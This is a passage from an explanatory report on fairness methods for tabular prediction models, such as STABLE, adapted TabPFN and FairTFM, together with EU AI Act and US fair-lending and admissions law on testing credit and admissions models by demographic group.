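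### Keeping predictions stable across states

Taturyan and colleagues' own method, STABLE, also prepares for a changing mix of groups. If a model gives a positive prediction to a share $r_0$ of one group and $r_1$ of the other, and the second group makes up a share π of the population, the overall share of positive predictions is

$$\Phi(\pi) = r_0 + \pi\,(r_1 - r_0)$$

If $r_0$ is 80% and $r_1$ is 40%, the overall share falls from 80% to 40% as the second group grows from none of the population to all of it. The line is flat only if the model satisfies demographic parity. STABLE is also designed to keep the line close to a target $t$, usually the average prediction of an ordinary model on the training data.

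The method trains 30 logistic regressions, each with the records weighted to represent a different mix of groups. It usually adds 20 more, trained after reversing some of the recorded outcomes, plus two programs, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no". It then combines their predictions, choosing the combination with the lowest estimated error among those that keep the average of $(\Phi(\pi)-t)^2$ over many values of π below a limit.

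Taturyan and colleagues trained each method on ACS Income records of 80,000 Californians and tested it on 11 other states, where 68% to 95% of residents are white. The parity gap is between racial groups, and the last column shows the largest difference between the overall share and the target in any state.

| Method | Accuracy | Parity gap, in points | Largest distance from the target, in points |
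|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 75.1% | 12.2 | 3.2 |
| Parity rule applied during training | 76.0% | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Parity adjustment after training | 75.3% | 4.0 | 6.9 |
| STABLE | 76.4% | 5.2 | 1.5 |
| Shifty | 65.1% | 0.6 | 40.3 |

STABLE more than halved the parity gap and was slightly more accurate than ordinary training. But on Adult, it lost more accuracy than other methods under a strict parity rule.

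Shifty's tiny parity gap is misleading because the model probably marks almost nobody as a high earner. The target rate should be close to 41%, the share of Californians with incomes above $50,000. A model that is off by 40 points must mark either almost nobody or about 80% of people as high earners. An accuracy of 65% fits the first possibility much better, since always answering "no" is right 63% of the time nationally.

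Keeping the share of positive predictions close to the target isn't necessarily good either. Only 27% of people in the South Dakota data earned more than $50,000, so a model that kept marking 41% of them as high earners would be wrong about at least 14 people in every 100. STABLE handles changes in who lives in a state, but when wages also differ, a steady share of positive predictions can be wrong.

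### Adapting a pretrained model for tables

TabPFN, one of the prior-fitted networks used with the CALD detector, predicts an outcome for a new person by comparing them with the training records. It assigns each record an attention weight, and the weights add up to 1. The predicted chance of "yes" is the total weight on records whose outcome was "yes". If few records come from the new person's group, most of the weight may fall on records from other groups.

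Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, measured how much of a model's attention went to records from a person's own group. They used artificial data in which two majority groups each supplied 45% of the records and two minority groups each supplied 5%. The share was 97% for a typical person from a majority group and 23% for a typical person from a minority group.

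Their remedy retrains 0.016% of TabPFN's parameters, which control how it distributes attention. One version uses group DRO without needing to know anyone's group. It sorts the records with each outcome into clusters of similar people and treats each cluster as a group. In the artificial data, this raised the typical minority figure from 23% to 56%. Another version makes several subsets of the training records, gets TabPFN's predictions from each, and trains against the worst mixture of those predictions.

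Kim and colleagues then trained models on ACS Income data from one state and tested them in another. They grouped people by both outcome and a personal attribute, so high earners of one sex, for example, would form a group. The table gives the lowest accuracy for any group. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees.

| Trained in → tested in | TabPFN | Adapted with clusters | Adapted with subsets | XGBoost |
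|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona → Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% | 62.0% |
| Massachusetts → Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% | 72.0% |
| Michigan → Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% | 59.0% |
| Average | 64.2% | 68.3% | 71.9% | 64.3% |

Both versions raised the average but made results worse when the training data came from Massachusetts, where 47% of people earn more than $50,000, compared with 37% nationally. An ordinary model tends to miss many high earners when they are scarcer, and the adapted model probably gains by predicting high income more often. There was less of this problem to correct in Massachusetts.

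Such gains can come with more errors on other groups, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. In a dataset on credit-card default, adapting TabPFN with clusters raised worst-group accuracy from 31% to 60%, and the average over the four groups from 65% to 69%. Suppose the worst group was one of the two groups of defaulters, and the model was about equally accurate on both groups of defaulters and on both groups of people who repay. Then the adapted model catches about twice as many defaulters but wrongly flags about a fifth of the people who repay, up from a few percent. A lender could get a similar result by lowering the cutoff at which an ordinary model predicts default.

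The training objective mattered more than which part of TabPFN was retrained. Across five datasets, including Adult and credit-card default, ordinary retraining of nearly the whole model left average worst-group accuracy at 48%. Group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst-performing group, raised it to 69% when the whole model was retrained and to 73% when only a small part was.

### A pretrained model that hides group membership

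Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, build fairness into pretraining. Their model, FairTFM, learned from 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, a program picked a random column to stand in for a sensitive attribute such as race or sex. One part of the network learned to predict the outcome and another to predict the sensitive attribute. Training adjusted the part of the network they shared to make the sensitive attribute harder to predict. A setting called λ controls the strength of this adjustment.

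They tested FairTFM on 120 census tasks, combining the five folktables problems with three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states.

| Model | Accuracy | Parity gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 74.4% | 11.6 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 |
| FairTFM, λ = 0.7 | 72.9% | 7.7 |
| FairTFM, λ = 25 | 68.8% | 5.9 |

With the lower setting, FairTFM matched the accuracy of logistic regression and had a smaller parity gap. On income data from Alabama, it was competitive with ordinary models trained under fairness rules, although those models had smaller differences in error rates between age groups.

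The network hides group membership. With λ at 25, a separate classifier trained to guess the sensitive attribute had an AUROC of 0.54 using FairTFM's internal representation and 0.78 using the original features. But under relation shift, hiding group membership may not help the group's members, as in the example with two pass marks.

The training and test records in these tasks came from the same state, and every group was included in training. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a group missing from the training data.

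### Language models that read census records as text

A general language model can make the same predictions if a program first writes each record out in words, such as "occupation: nurse; usual hours per week: 38". In *Evaluating Language Models as Risk Scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested 17 language models on census tasks this way, without training them on any of the records. The answers were highly informative about who had the outcome, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated. They were too uncertain in models trained only to continue text and too confident in models further trained to follow instructions.

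Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, used a language model only to convert written records into lists of numbers, then trained smaller models on those numbers. Across 7,650 pairs of training and test populations, this representation alone improved accuracy in some pairs but not in others. Models trained on it adapted well to a new population after further training on as few as 32 records with known outcomes from that population. The language model's general knowledge about jobs and places may make those records more informative.

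### Do well-tuned trees do just as well?

Ordinary tree ensembles, such as random forests and boosted trees, are worth trying before any of these methods. In 2022, Gardner and colleagues compared 17 types of model on eight datasets, including Adult, ACS Income and German credit, and tried more than 340,000 combinations of model and settings. Each dataset had four groups defined by two attributes, usually race and sex. Tree ensembles matched or beat the methods designed for fairness or robustness on overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and the gap between groups. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy on two datasets, but the differences were not statistically significant.

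Trees were also easier to use. Choosing robust neural networks by their own measure of risk sometimes gave much lower worst-group accuracy than choosing them by overall accuracy, while for trees the choice of measure hardly mattered. On ACS Income, training about 12,000 versions of XGBoost took one day on a single processor, while training 3,250 versions of one robust method took 58 days of GPU time.

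All the robust methods used a simple neural network, because their training procedures don't work directly with trees. The study's comparison therefore mixes the effect of the training goal with the effect of the model, so it can't show that robust training is useless. Gardner and colleagues suggest that trees may do well for small groups simply because they do well on tabular data in general.

The finding no longer holds when groups are defined partly by outcome. In Kim and colleagues' tests on five datasets, XGBoost averaged 46% in the worst group, compared with 73% for TabPFN adapted with clusters. On the transfers between states, XGBoost averaged 64% and TabPFN adapted with subsets averaged 72%. Much of that advantage could come from predicting "yes" more often, so the fairest comparison would be with a tree model that uses a lower cutoff.

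For groups defined only by race and sex, these newer results don't overturn the 2022 finding, because they measure something different. The random forest that was very accurate for women in Adult, but missed almost half of the high earners among them, would succeed by the 2022 measure and fail by the 2026 one.

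## Laws on testing credit and admissions models by group

To test a model on group B, and to fix it in most ways, an organization needs to know who belongs to the group and what their outcomes were. Whether a bank or university may hold that information depends on where it operates. The European Union already lets organizations use sensitive data to look for bias, and from December 2027 it will require representative data for new credit-scoring and admissions systems. The United States has no general rule of this kind, and it restricts lenders from asking about race for most loans other than mortgages.

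### What the EU asks of training data

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for uses it calls high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, including systems that judge a person's creditworthiness or decide who gets into a school or university. The list leaves out systems that detect financial fraud and those that score companies rather than people.

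The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current wording of the data rules. The data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place where it will be used. The requirement about place would matter for a case like the Californian income model in Puerto Rico. The provider (the organization that develops the system) must identify gaps in the data, look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against them.

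Article 10's rules cover test data as well as training data, so a provider couldn't test a model only on the group it was trained on. But the article sets no minimum share for any group. A fixed minimum would be hard to justify, since a small share of women was nearly enough in the Californian income data.

Representative data would not have corrected the Federal Reserve score's overprediction for Black borrowers, so Article 10's duty to look for bias may matter more than its duty to collect representative data. But Article 10 doesn't specify how to measure bias, and a provider that checked only AUROC could miss a large error in the predicted probabilities.

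### When the EU rules apply

The data rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, as the law firm Garrigues explains in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026). The European Union postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias, in its current form |
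| 2 December 2027 | Data rules for new credit-scoring and admissions systems |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities |

As of December 2026, Article 10 doesn't yet bind any bank or university. Other systems already in use by December 2027 will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A private bank that launches a model in November 2027 could keep using it for years without meeting the data rules.

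### Using sensitive data to look for bias

EU data-protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion and health. Sex and age are not among them, so a bank can compare its model's results for men and women under the ordinary rules. It needs a specific legal basis to compare ethnic groups, and Article 4a of the AI Act provides one.

An earlier version covered only providers of high-risk systems. The European Union has extended it to deployers, the organizations that use a system, and to AI systems that are not high-risk. All of them must meet six conditions:

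- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
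- Its records explain why it needed the data.

A lender should often be able to meet the first condition, because features alone can't reveal a relation shift. The ban on sharing is a bigger obstacle for small banks, which might each have too few borrowers from a minority group to test their models and could not pool their ethnicity records. The deletion rule also makes monitoring harder. A bank may wait two years to see who defaults, and if it then corrects the model and deletes the ethnicity records, it will have to collect new ones to check whether the correction worked.

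Article 4a is a permission, so it doesn't oblige applicants to reveal their ethnicity or banks to test credit scores they buy from other companies. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data-protection authorities advised in January 2026 that the processing Article 4a permits should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited in scope. The final text requires strict necessity.

### When American lenders may ask about race

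The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 at first covered only discrimination by sex and marital status. Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and other grounds in 1976. Regulation B, which implements the law, generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race or sex, on the theory that lenders without this information can't misuse it.

Mortgages are the main exception. When someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home, the lender must ask about their race, ethnicity and sex, but they may decline to answer. Small-business loans will be another exception. In 2010, Congress required lenders to collect the race, ethnicity and sex of business owners, and lenders must comply by 1 January 2028 under a 2026 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

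For other loans, such as car loans and credit cards, a lender may ask applicants their race as part of a "self-test" of its compliance with ECOA, if it tells them that they need not answer. The CFPB now reads ECOA as covering only intentional discrimination, so it is less clear whether a study of a model's accuracy by race counts as a test of compliance.

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't require training data to represent racial groups. Its closest equivalent to Article 10 of the EU AI Act is a rule about age. A credit-scoring system may use an applicant's age only if the system is "demonstrably and statistically sound". Under Regulation B, this means, among other things, that its developer used data on both good and bad credit risks from a reasonably recent period.

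### Estimating race from names and addresses

Lenders that can't ask about race often estimate it, as Blattner and Nelson did for mortgage applicants. A common method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames and neighborhoods. For a person with surname $s$ who lives in area $g$, the estimated chance of belonging to racial group $r$ is

$$P(r\mid s,g)=\frac{P(r\mid s)\,P(g\mid r)}{\sum_k P(k\mid s)\,P(g\mid k)}$$

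Here $P(r\mid s)$ is the share of people with that surname who belong to group $r$, and $P(g\mid r)$ is the share of the country's group $r$ who live in that area. The sum covers all the groups. Suppose half the people with a surname are Black and half are white, and a neighborhood is home to 4 of every million Black Americans and 1 of every million white Americans. The chance that a resident with that surname is Black is then (0.5 × 4) / (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1), or 80%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live.

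Several lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may use estimates of applicants' race to check themselves, but it declined, as it explains in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). It said that the guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over the other laws involved. The rule doesn't prohibit the practice, but this doesn't extend to putting the estimated race into the credit model itself, because Regulation B bars lenders from basing decisions on race.

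### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

A lending policy has a disparate impact if it appears neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. A model that turned away many good applicants from group B because its developer had few records from that group could be an example. For decades, such a practice could be illegal under Regulation B even if nobody intended to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. This gave lenders a reason to test their models by race and look for better alternatives.

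The CFPB removed that language in April 2026, effective 21 July. Regulation B now states that ECOA doesn't prohibit neutral practices unless a lender uses a neutral criterion as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, intending to help or harm a group. A model that is inaccurate for group B only because of missing records would not fall under that exception.

The legal dispute is mainly about wording. ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, and the CFPB argues that this phrase concerns a lender's reasons. The Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise unavailable" because of race, a phrase the Supreme Court read in 2015 as referring to effects. But the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under that law's section on home loans too, which lacks that phrase. The CFPB replies that the same section contains an exemption for appraisers that would be pointless without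 disparate-impact liability, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. Its opponents also point to a statement in a 1976 Senate report that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB accepts that the report supports them but gives it less weight than the text.

Opponents of the rule have filed at least two lawsuits. In *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (National Fair Housing Alliance, 2026), the plaintiffs argue that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority. They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

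The rule does not change other laws. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and lenders of all kinds can face them under some state laws. These lenders still have a legal reason to test their models by race, even though ECOA no longer gives them one under the CFPB's reading.

### What one lender could measure

Suppose a lender has made 20,000 loans, 19,000 to people in ethnic group A and 1,000 to people in group B. Its model predicts that 10% of each group will default. In fact 10% of A and 13% of B do.

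| Type of lender | Must its data represent group B? | How it can find out who is in B |
|---|---|---|
| EU bank, personal loans | For new systems from December 2027 | Ask, under the six conditions |
| US mortgage lender | No | Ask, as Regulation B requires |
| US car lender | No | Estimate from names and addresses, or possibly ask in a self-test |
| US small-business lender | No | Ask, by January 2028 if the new rule covers it |

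If everyone answers, the EU bank and the US mortgage lender will see 130 defaults in group B, when the model predicted 100. If the model were right about B, chance would produce a count that high only about 0.1% of the time, so both can be confident that the model is wrong about B.

The car lender's measurement is less accurate because it relies on estimates of who belongs to group B. Suppose it labels 1,000 people as B, of whom 700 really are. If the labeling errors are unrelated to repayment, there are 91 defaults among the 700 and 30 among the other 300, for a total of 121. The excess then appears to be 2.1 percentage points instead of 3, which is still enough to raise suspicion. A lender with a quarter as many loans would see about 30 defaults instead of the predicted 25, a difference that happens by chance about one time in six.

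Estimates of group membership can also exaggerate a problem. They most reliably identify people in B who live in neighborhoods where B is common. If those 700 people have a default rate of 16% and the other 300 have a rate of 6%, the labeled group has 142 defaults, and the excess looks like 4.2 points.

A US lender can't fix the error with a separate model or cutoff for each race, even if it measures the error perfectly, because that would be intentional discrimination. It can add features that make the groups more comparable, such as bank-account data, and apply the new model to everyone. It could also lend to some applicants at random to fill gaps in its records. For-profit lenders could once set up special credit programs for a particular racial group, which would also have produced repayment records for that group. But the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* explains that the 2026 rule bars them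 from using race, color, national origin or sex to define who qualifies.

### What the Harvard ruling means for admissions models

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by considering applicants' race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if they treat it as evidence about that individual.

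The ruling concerns admission decisions and doesn't prohibit colleges from recording students' race or from comparing predicted and actual grades by race after the decisions are made, as LSAC does for law schools. A college could therefore train a model without race, use it, and later check whether it was accurate for Black students.

The college is much more limited in how it can act on the result. It can't add points to Black applicants' scores if the model underpredicts Black students' grades, or subtract points if the model overpredicts them, as LSAC found on average. It could still add information about applicants' high schools.

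Choosing between two race-blind models is harder to judge. A college that picks the one with more accurate predictions for every group has a reason unrelated to race. It faces greater legal risk if it picks the one that admits more Black students, because the Supreme Court warned that schools can't do indirectly what they can't do directly. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a race-neutral admissions policy at a Virginia high school that critics said was meant to change the school's racial mix. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which leaves the question open for the rest of the country.

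American colleges face little federal legal pressure to test admissions models by group. The main civil rights law for institutions with federal funding doesn't authorize disparate-impact liability, as the CFPB notes in discussing an earlier Supreme Court case. In the EU, a university that develops its own admissions system will have to look for bias once Article 10 of the AI Act applies.

The CFPB also cites the Harvard ruling in its lending rule, arguing that the threat of disparate-impact claims pushes lenders to balance their decisions by race. Critics respond that the case was about race-based admissions, and that lenders, unlike selective colleges, don't have a fixed number of places to fill. Neither argument is an objection to measuring a model's errors.

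### Should institutions collect group labels?

The best argument for collecting demographic data is that nothing else can show whether a model is accurate for a group. Removing race from a model doesn't make its errors equal, and rough estimates of race can hide the errors, as they did when VantageScore relied on ZIP codes. Lenders also see some value in the data, and several that supported the CFPB's rule still wanted to keep studying the racial effects of their policies, partly to guide their business plans.

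One argument against collecting applicants' race is that lenders might use it in their decisions. Keeping group labels away from the people and programs that make decisions reduces this risk, but data can leak, and for some groups a leaked list of members would be dangerous. People who fear discrimination may also be the least willing to state their group, so the labels may be missing for the people the test is meant to protect.

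Institutions also have a self-interested reason to avoid group labels, because a lender that measures a racial gap creates evidence that others could use against it in court. In 1996, Congress tried to address this by giving some legal protection to lenders that test themselves and correct what they find. But the protection is narrow and generally doesn't cover statistical analysis of existing loan files.

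A third party, rather than the lender, could hold the race labels. The Federal Reserve and Bakker and colleagues both matched credit files to government records of race, so lenders never had to ask applicants their race. But only a government can arrange such a match on a national scale, and a study every decade or two can't replace checking each new model.
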